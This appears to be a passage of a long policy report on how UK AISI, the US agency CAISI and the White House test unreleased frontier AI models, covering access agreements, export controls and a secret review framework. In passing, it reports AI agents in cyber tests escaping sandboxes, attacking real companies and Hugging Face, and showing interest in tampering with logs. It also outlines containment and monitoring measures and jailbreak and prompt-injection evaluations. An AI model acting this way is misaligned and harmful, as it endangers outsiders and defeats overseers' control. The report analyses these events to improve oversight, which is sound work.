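Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Staff must now justify it each time. The institute also announced finer controls on where agents can connect, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. By the time of iTnews' report, the institute had searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behavior it might have missed. METR, which had examined the OpenAI break-in, is to carry out an independent review, and the institute is giving it the transcripts.

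No law required the institute to do any of this, just as no law required Anthropic to let it test Mythos 5.

### Access by agreement

UK AISI has failed to get access to models before because it relied on voluntary agreements. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to provide their models before release. In 2024 a committee of MPs reported that the institute, then a few months old, had been unable to access some of them, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to name the companies that had not given access, according to Wired-Gov.

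Access improved after that. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, and by the end of the year they had jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. AISI's record of its work also lists partnerships with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its first Mythos model from the public. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings within a week.

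The institute's money and expertise help explain why companies cooperate. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts the institute's government backing at £360 million, while its American counterpart, CAISI, was to receive about $10 million this year. Companies also benefit because the institute's red team tells them how it got past their safeguards, and they fix the weaknesses.

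None of this helped the institute in September, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their new models from it. Politico cited two anonymous sources for the request, one a senior administration official. In a letter published that month, the institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear when it released Mythos 5.1 that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the letter.

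British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Any such loss does not seem to have been total, since the institute published a test of GPT-6 Astra on September 28. On October 12, Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models and described weeks of talks with the companies and the US government to "retain access". He did not list all the models. The institute evidently had Mythos 5.1 soon afterwards, because the October 23 paper includes results for it.

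The episode lasted only a few weeks, but it showed that Britain needs permission from the developer and, in practice, from the US government to test an American model before release, and neither is legally required to give it.

### What the Commons committee recommended

On November 18 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, proposed a legal basis for access. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praises the institute's work but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers for model access.

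Developers told MPs on a House of Commons select committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that companies set different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It wants developers of high-risk systems to produce safety assessments before deployment, with independent scrutiny. It also wants mandatory reporting of incidents and near-misses.

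A new regulator, separate from UK AISI, would enforce the rules. It could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. UK AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk to accept. The separation would keep UK AISI from judging an incident in its own test, an advantage that July's events make obvious.

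The committee's powers would apply during development as well as at release, so they would cover models that companies use only internally. They would be hard to enforce because, as the report notes, American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Britain could make access a condition of selling in the country, but it could not force a company to hand over a model that the US government had told it to withhold.

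By convention the government answers a select committee within two months, so a formal reply would be due in January 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham addressed some of the same issues on November 30, when he proposed four safeguards to a different committee of MPs, including incident reporting by developers and assessment by independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. But he presented them as the basis for an international agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. He offered companies the institute's help in evaluating their models, which leaves them to decide whether to accept it.

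Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission the legal power to evaluate a general-purpose AI model, either to check compliance when a company's documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. As adopted, the Act set these enforcement powers to begin on August 2, 2026. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a voluntary agreement can give British testers a model earlier than the Commission could demand it.

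## How secure testing works under the CAISI agreements

The US government's access to unreleased models also rests on voluntary agreements. The first two, memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 29, 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created after a 2023 executive order. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute could receive each company's major new models before and after public release, and would work with the companies to research ways to measure and reduce risks. The institute and its British counterpart also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

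NIST described this access in terms of public release, so an agreement worded this way probably would not have covered the research prototype in the Hugging Face break-in.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI had by then renegotiated its two older agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, President Trump's AI policy program. Staff from other agencies may now join evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, CAISI's group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which matters because a realistic question about weapons or hacking may itself be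 secret.

By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break the figure down, so outsiders can't tell how many evaluations came before a release, how long the testers had, or whether a developer changed anything as a result.

CAISI's mandate covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, as well as backdoors and other hidden malicious behavior in foreign models. NIST does not list loss of control among the risks, although CAISI's researchers have written about models that cheat on agent evaluations.

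### What CAISI has published

Most of the model evaluations CAISI has published since 2025 are of Chinese models, partly because the Action Plan directs it to publish those. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI carried out in April 2026 and released on May 1, has the most detailed account of its method.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look weak. It ran the model on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up. Two of the benchmarks used questions that were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on the answers.

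Here are some of the results, with two American models for comparison.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewrite a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Solve abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
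| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Overall score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The overall score comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats the models as students and the tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

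p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the values of ability (θ) and difficulty (δ) that best fit all the results, giving the five fields equal weight. It then converts θ to a scale on which each 200-point increase multiplies the odds of success by about three. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it should solve about 93 percent of the time a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

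CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with models only two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks, since the model did well on the ones DeepSeek reported and worse on others, including the two with unpublished questions. This is a good argument for letting a government body write its own tests and keep them secret. The eight-month figure is a rough measure, though, because it averages over a near tie in mathematics and a wide gap in hacking, and CAISI estimated the hacking score from a sample of the challenges.

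An earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published in September 2025, also tested how easily outsiders could misuse them. In a simulated environment, CAISI planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents were working on. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than those based on the leading American models. That model also answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* opens with Lutnick's comment that "American AI dominates". The measurements may well be sound, but the Commerce Department, which publishes them, also promotes the American companies.

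In July 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model that Hugging Face had used to investigate a break-in to its systems. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of an OpenAI model released six months before GLM-5.2, and its hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2. CAISI also tested the model's resistance to jailbreaks, but NIST points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

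None of these evaluations needed a Chinese developer's permission, because the weights were public, so they show how CAISI measures ability but not how it handles someone else's secret model. The joint CAISI and UK AISI assessment in July of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, comes a little closer to showing that. For comparison, the testers ran American models with their surrounding safeguards switched off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared six days after the model's release.

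One part of the assessment used 41 flaws in the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages. The leading American models were able to run code of their choosing in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

### What each kind of access can reveal

Before a test starts, the agency and the developer have to agree on what access the testers will get. The simplest arrangement is to let the testers send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer would. This shows them what a member of the public could get from the model, including by jailbreaking it. But if the model refuses to write an attack program, they do not learn whether it could have written one.

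Developers frequently supply testers with models that have what NIST calls "reduced or removed safeguards", a phrase that covers two kinds of safeguard. Some are filters around the model, which the developer can simply turn off. Others are refusals trained into the model itself, and removing them requires a separately trained version. Testers need to know which safeguards have been reduced or removed, because a model with its filters off may still refuse requests. They also need the ordinary version to judge how well the safeguards work.

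Neither version shows how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test, and longer access or more questions would not change that. The newer models' good results in the UK institute's experiments are in doubt for the same reason.

Internal records let testers examine work the model did before they arrived. METR's investigators had OpenAI's transcripts but could not run the prototype, so they could not test their explanation by changing the circumstances and watching what the agents did. The researchers who replayed the British incident could run the model as often as they liked, but knew too little about its training. To explain an incident as well as describe it, an agency would need access to both the developer's internal records and the model itself.

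Testers with access to a model's weights can see its internal calculations, which lets them design stronger attacks on its safeguards and examine how it arrives at an answer. They can also train it further to see what someone who stole the weights could make it do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, is the best-known argument for this access. Casper and colleagues also recommend giving auditors documents, code and the results of internal tests, because the weights don't show how the company trained or used the model.

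An agency that has the weights won't necessarily do any of this. CAISI had DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights, but in its published evaluation it used them only to run the model on benchmarks. Research on reading a model's intentions from its internal workings is also still too immature to be used to certify that a model is safe.

### Where the weights stay

Testers can have this kind of access without taking a copy of the model. The developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let agency staff connect remotely, or invite them to its offices. In its announcements of the agreements, NIST did not specify which arrangement CAISI uses.

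Security specialists generally want as few copies of a model's weights as possible. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, identifies 38 ways an attacker might steal them, from bribing an employee to exploiting a software flaw. It recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. A copy at a government agency adds more systems and people to protect, and an agency holding several companies' weights would be an attractive target for foreign spies.

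The case for moving the weights to the agency is that the agency would control the test. If a model runs on the developer's machines, the developer may be able to see the questions. It could train later models on them, even by accident, and secret questions would reach people without security clearances. The agency would also have to rely on the developer's logs and on the developer's word that the agency was testing the right version.

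CAISI is looking for a way around this choice. In March it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing on material held by different organizations. They aim to evaluate models even when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). In principle, the developer would keep its weights private, the agency would keep its questions private, and both would learn the result. This is still research, and the only application NIST names is measuring AI's effects on work and productivity, which is much less sensitive than testing whether a model can hack a bank.

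This kind of confidential computing would protect secrets from the people involved in a test. It would do little to stop an agent from breaking out, which requires isolating the machines the agent works on.

### A cyber test with the safeguards off

To test whether an unreleased model could attack a company's network without human help, CAISI could use The Last Ones, an exercise that it and UK AISI used to test Kimi K3. The exercise simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to get all the way through, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

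The developer would supply a version of the new model with its filters off, and both sides would record exactly which version it was and what the testers were allowed to do with it. The agency would limit access to a few named people, check their backgrounds and conflicts of interest, and give each a separate account so that the logs showed who had done what. Any of the developer's engineers who could see secret test questions would need the same checks.

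Next, a person or a script would have to follow the intended route from beginning to end to confirm that the exercise can be solved, since tasks that were impossible, or seemed so, contributed to both the OpenAI and the UK incidents. The testers would also check that no fictional company shared a web address with a real one, because that coincidence led Claude Opus 4.7 to target a real business.

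The machines the agent works on should have no internet connection. Anthropic found that merely telling the model it is offline does not work. The agent still needs software tools, so the testers would copy these onto the machines beforehand instead of providing a package server like the one through which OpenAI's agents escaped. Each of the ten attempts would start on a fresh copy of the network, with no shared storage, so that one agent could not leave messages for the next. Any passwords in the exercise would be useless elsewhere. Before starting the model, the agency would have human hackers try to break out of the test network.

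This makes the test less realistic than the UK institute's. The testers could imitate some of the internet, though the model may notice the imitation. They could store copies of useful web pages inside the sandbox, or have another model generate the outside world's replies, as researchers did when they replayed the British incident.

The instructions would list the machines the agent may attack and forbid attacks on anything else. In the UK replays, an explicit order not to attack prevented most attacks but not all, so such an order can't replace a closed network.

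During the test, the testers would keep records of every command and network connection on machines the agent could not reach, because some of OpenAI's agents had shown interest in tampering with such records. A second model could read the agent's reasoning as it appeared and alert a person to anything suspicious, but plausible reasoning might fool it, as it probably would have fooled one of Anthropic's monitors. A simple rule could stop the run whenever the agent tried to contact an outside address, whatever its reasoning. The agency would have somebody on duty for the whole test, including nights and weekends, so that it would not learn of an attack days late, as the UK institute did.

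The person on duty should be able to cut off the model and freeze the machines without asking the developer or a superior. The agency and the developer would decide in advance which events justify stopping a test. OpenAI's on-call staff had to make that judgment in the middle of a test, and advised letting it continue. The agency and the developer would also need a rule for when to restart, since OpenAI restarted too soon. The plan would also name who must warn the people affected if something escaped.

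After testing, CAISI would give the developer its scores and the transcripts behind them, early enough for the company to act before release. The agency would then delete its copy of the weights, if it had one, and cancel the passwords and keys. Deleting the logs at the same time would be unwise, since Anthropic found its fourth incident in transcripts that were months old. Test transcripts can contain working attack methods, so they would need nearly as much protection as the model.

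Even a perfectly contained test would leave much uncertain. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Nobody defends the simulated network, so success there does not mean that the model could beat a well-run security team. Because the network is closed, testers also could not see how far a model would go against real outsiders, although they could check the logs for attempts to reach them. For an agency worried about loss of control, those attempts could be more informative than the score.

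### Money, staff and directors

Testing this carefully takes money and experienced people, and CAISI is short of both. Its annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has lost staff, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

CAISI has also had three heads since April. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days over his ties to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, came from the Commerce Department and left after three months. A Commerce Department official described his appointment as temporary from the start, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Fall's resignation became public on July 20, the day before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The White House was considering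 sanctions on Chinese AI companies at the time, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head and still held both jobs in early November.

In June, White House officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put Trump's new executive order into effect, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also told it to take down the announcement of its May agreements. CAISI kept testing models internally. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's power, while David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow new products.

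Despite the halt, assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July. In August members of Congress asked why publication had stopped, and by November ABC News was reporting that the center no longer published its research. If that continues, outsiders won't be able to check the center's methods the way they can for DeepSeek V4 Pro, or learn what it finds in American models.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes this to a White House official who spoke to the technology news site The Information. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the center. Two former officials separately told the Associated Press, in a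 report carried by ABC News, that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Supporters of the move think a center closer to the president might get more attention and perhaps more money. That attention matters, because CAISI's findings have an effect only if somebody with power acts on them. But being closer to the president also makes the findings harder for anyone else to trust, especially if they are secret. Much of CAISI's future role also depends on the classified tests that the June order called for, in which security agencies have a larger part.

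### The Future of AI Innovation Act

No law establishes CAISI, so a commerce secretary could rename it, as Lutnick did, or close it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to make it a permanent part of NIST. On February 26, 2026, Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill that would do so, together with Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republican Marsha Blackburn. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

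The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would require NIST to set up the center within 90 days to help companies and agencies develop voluntary practices for assessing AI systems. The center could assess models itself, but only with public information or whatever companies chose to provide, and the bill rules out any new enforcement power. A developer could still refuse to show the center a model, whereas Warner's bill would make access for the NSA compulsory.

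Under the bill, each company would decide which of its material was confidential. Only the company and the center could see that material, and the public could not obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. NIST could share combined information that did not identify anyone. These protections should make companies more willing to hand over sensitive records. But the May agreements let staff from other agencies take part in CAISI's evaluations, and if "the Center" in the bill means only the center's own staff, the bill would keep those other staff from seeing the confidential material.

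The bill's testbed program has the same difficulty. Within a year, NIST and the Energy Department would have to start a joint program of testbeds, facilities where developers could volunteer their AI models for testing. The program would give priority to security weaknesses, including a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own, and could use classified facilities at the national laboratories. But the bill limits access to a company's confidential material to the company and NIST, leaving out the Energy Department. Congress would probably have to fix the wording before the laboratories could test a secret model.

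The bill also has a section on hiring more technical experts, which would help with the staff shortage. The testbed program would end after seven years, but the center would be permanent.

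## The White House's classified testing framework

CAISI is a civilian body, and until June 2026 it regularly published some of its assessments. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a second testing process. Security agencies lead this process, and much of it is secret.

The order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to design the process. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of NIST. The order never mentions CAISI. Some administration officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, according to Hindustan Times.

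### What the order provides

The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark to test a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether each model meets that threshold after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know exactly where the threshold lies. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, and the order does not mention biological weapons or a model's tendency to exceed its instructions.

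Everything after that depends on the developer's cooperation. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", meaning selected organizations that receive it early so they can strengthen their defenses. The government and the developer choose these partners together. A developer that allowed only two days of access would still be following the order. The order does not set a standard that a model has to meet or specify what happens if reviewers find problems.

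Under Section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer limits only what that section authorizes, and another clause preserves whatever powers departments have under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that felt forced to submit a model could not sue based on the disclaimer. Such clauses are routine in executive orders, but these soon became important.

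Trump had canceled the signing of an earlier draft, which provided for 90 days of review, on May 21 because he feared it would slow American companies down. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* describes that review as mandatory. But a critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought the signed order was almost identical to the leaked draft apart from the shorter review period.

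### Gold Eagle

The order also directed the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14.

Capable models can find flaws faster than programmers can fix them. If several companies scan the same program, they waste effort and may overwhelm its maintainers with duplicate reports. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which ones to fix first and help distribute the patches. The order also encourages agencies to give defenders access to covered models where appropriate, and names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples.

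Gold Eagle gives the government a practical reason to want new models early, although it does not test them. Defenders can use a new model to find their own weaknesses before attackers get a similar one. Gold Eagle also creates a sensitive collection of unpatched flaws. The NSA, which both protects American computer networks and spies on foreign ones, helps run Gold Eagle, and the order does not address whether the agency may keep a flaw secret for its own use. The government has not disclosed the participants, their terms or the legal basis, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*.

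### The June export controls

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department acted against two models that Anthropic had already deployed. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Fable 5, Anthropic's public model, and gotten it to identify software vulnerabilities.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required the company to obtain a license before exporting Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to any country, or transferring either to any "foreign person" wherever located. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter also cut off Anthropic's foreign employees.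 The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

Anthropic and the White House disagree about whether the controls were necessary. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that other available models could do the same things and that defenders did them routinely. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. But a senior White House official described the controls to Politico as "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company to cooperate, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

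The safeguards may well have had a real hole that added little to what attackers could already do, and the government would have had difficulty showing that it added more. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The department therefore acted without a formal review by the security agencies that Trump had just asked to judge models' hacking ability.

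On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on July 1. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organizations.

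In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable "and future models", according to DW. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The Atlantic Council notes that the two sides negotiated the agreement in private, whereas Commerce explains many of its export restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Other developers therefore learned that the government could force a model offline, but not what would prompt it to.

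### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26. After it showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities, officials asked it to start with a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed and told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". According to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*, the company said that this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default", but considered it the best way to get wider access later.

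On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. By then the partners had had access to the models for less than two weeks. De Mooy (2026), a policy consultant, noted in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the criteria for choosing the partners were still unpublished in August.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics with very different politics concluded from these events that the government was licensing AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, calls the order an involuntary preapproval system that is voluntary only in name. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De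 Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest version of the argument. It argues that the government's steps together create a licensing system, though none does alone, because the government decides which standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use the models.

A licensing system normally requires permission before a sale, penalizes companies that sell without it, and has some standard for granting it. There is good evidence of a permission requirement. OpenAI waited for approval before its broad launch, and the government has acknowledged having 28 records, almost all of them emails to AI companies, that identify trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index of withheld documents that describes these records. They date from June 25, the day before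 the GPT-5.6 preview, to September 17, so officials were approving early customers before the framework existed and continued well after it was finished. The names came from customer lists that the companies had submitted, and the index does not show whether officials ever rejected a name.

The evidence that a developer would be penalized for skipping review is weaker. Commerce acted against Anthropic over a particular jailbreak in models already in use, before the framework existed, so it was not punishing the company for skipping a review. The Center for American Progress nonetheless reads the action as a threat to every developer, and OpenAI gave in to the government's request only two weeks later. No company is publicly known to have released a covered model without offering it for review, so the consequences of doing so are unknown. Export controls are also a poor way to penalize a developer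 for this. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners, and a developer that could might have kept serving them.

Companies may also take part out of self-interest. Just Security, a national security law site, notes that industries often accept voluntary rules for that reason, and suggests looking at how the order empowers both the companies and the White House. Government review could reassure customers and put competitors outside the process at a disadvantage.

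The public has not seen a standard. The classified threshold determines which models the government wants to examine, but the order does not specify which of those are fit for release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, takes the disclaimer more seriously than most critics do and interprets it as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the FDA approves drugs. The paper also argues that a government benchmark for dangerous abilities is exactly what a mandatory system would need.

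"Licensing in practice" fairly describes how the government treated OpenAI and Anthropic in June and July. It fits the framework that followed less clearly, because no developer is known to have refused to take part or to have had a model rejected. The term also implies protections that are not visible here. A drug company applying for approval knows roughly what it must prove, gets a decision with reasons and can appeal. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

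### The framework completed in August

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete. The index of withheld records lists a seven-page document from July 31 titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 officials went through the final version with those three companies, as well as Meta, Nvidia and a few others.

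Outsiders know about the framework's contents mainly from leaks after that meeting. Sources told Axios that it covers models that have state-of-the-art abilities, pose national security risks and are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights private. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This vagueness may matter less if the NSA's classified threshold determines in practice which models are covered, but a developer that hasn't seen the threshold can't tell whether it does.

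The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Many officials worry most about open-weight models from China, which CAISI already tests without any framework. The gap is more serious for an American open-weight model, because its developer cannot withdraw it if a later test finds a danger. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

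Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. They asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the results more relevant to the product customers will get, but it leaves companies less time to fix anything, and the government learns nothing about earlier internal use.

According to leaked details, the model would stay in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. It could also mean government staff, since the order calls for protection against "insider risk" when agencies have access to a model. If Nolan is right, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of its own unreleased model for up to 30 days. No other known part of the framework restricts internal use.

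### The refusals to publish

The White House decided not to publish the framework and to give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Asked about this, a White House official said that unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials nevertheless told companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

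Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four federal bodies on September 1. It argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without oversight by Congress or the public. A week later, more than two dozen groups from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) posted, the groups accepted that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it.

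In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the identity of the trusted partners, the terms for joining Gold Eagle, and the legal authority for both programs. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between Protect Democracy and the government that month.

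On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totaled 60 pages. It withheld the framework partly on national security grounds, under an exemption that protects only properly classified information. In August the White House had spoken as if the framework were unclassified, so officials had either classified at least part of it since then or spoken imprecisely in August. For the emails about trusted partners, the office also argued that the names came from confidential customer lists. The only record it cited on legal authority was a May 24 draft of the executive order, which it withheld as privileged. It listed no terms for Gold Eagle. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

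### How much secrecy the tests need

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. Publishing it would let developers train models for the tests and would show foreign governments which attacks American agencies consider possible and which they have not thought of. An adversary could also learn from a score that a certain model is worth stealing. A columnist at Semafor adds that early access is valuable mainly because it gives the government a head start on new hacking abilities, for attack as well as defense, and that a government would want to keep such knowledge private anyway. He thinks there is not much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

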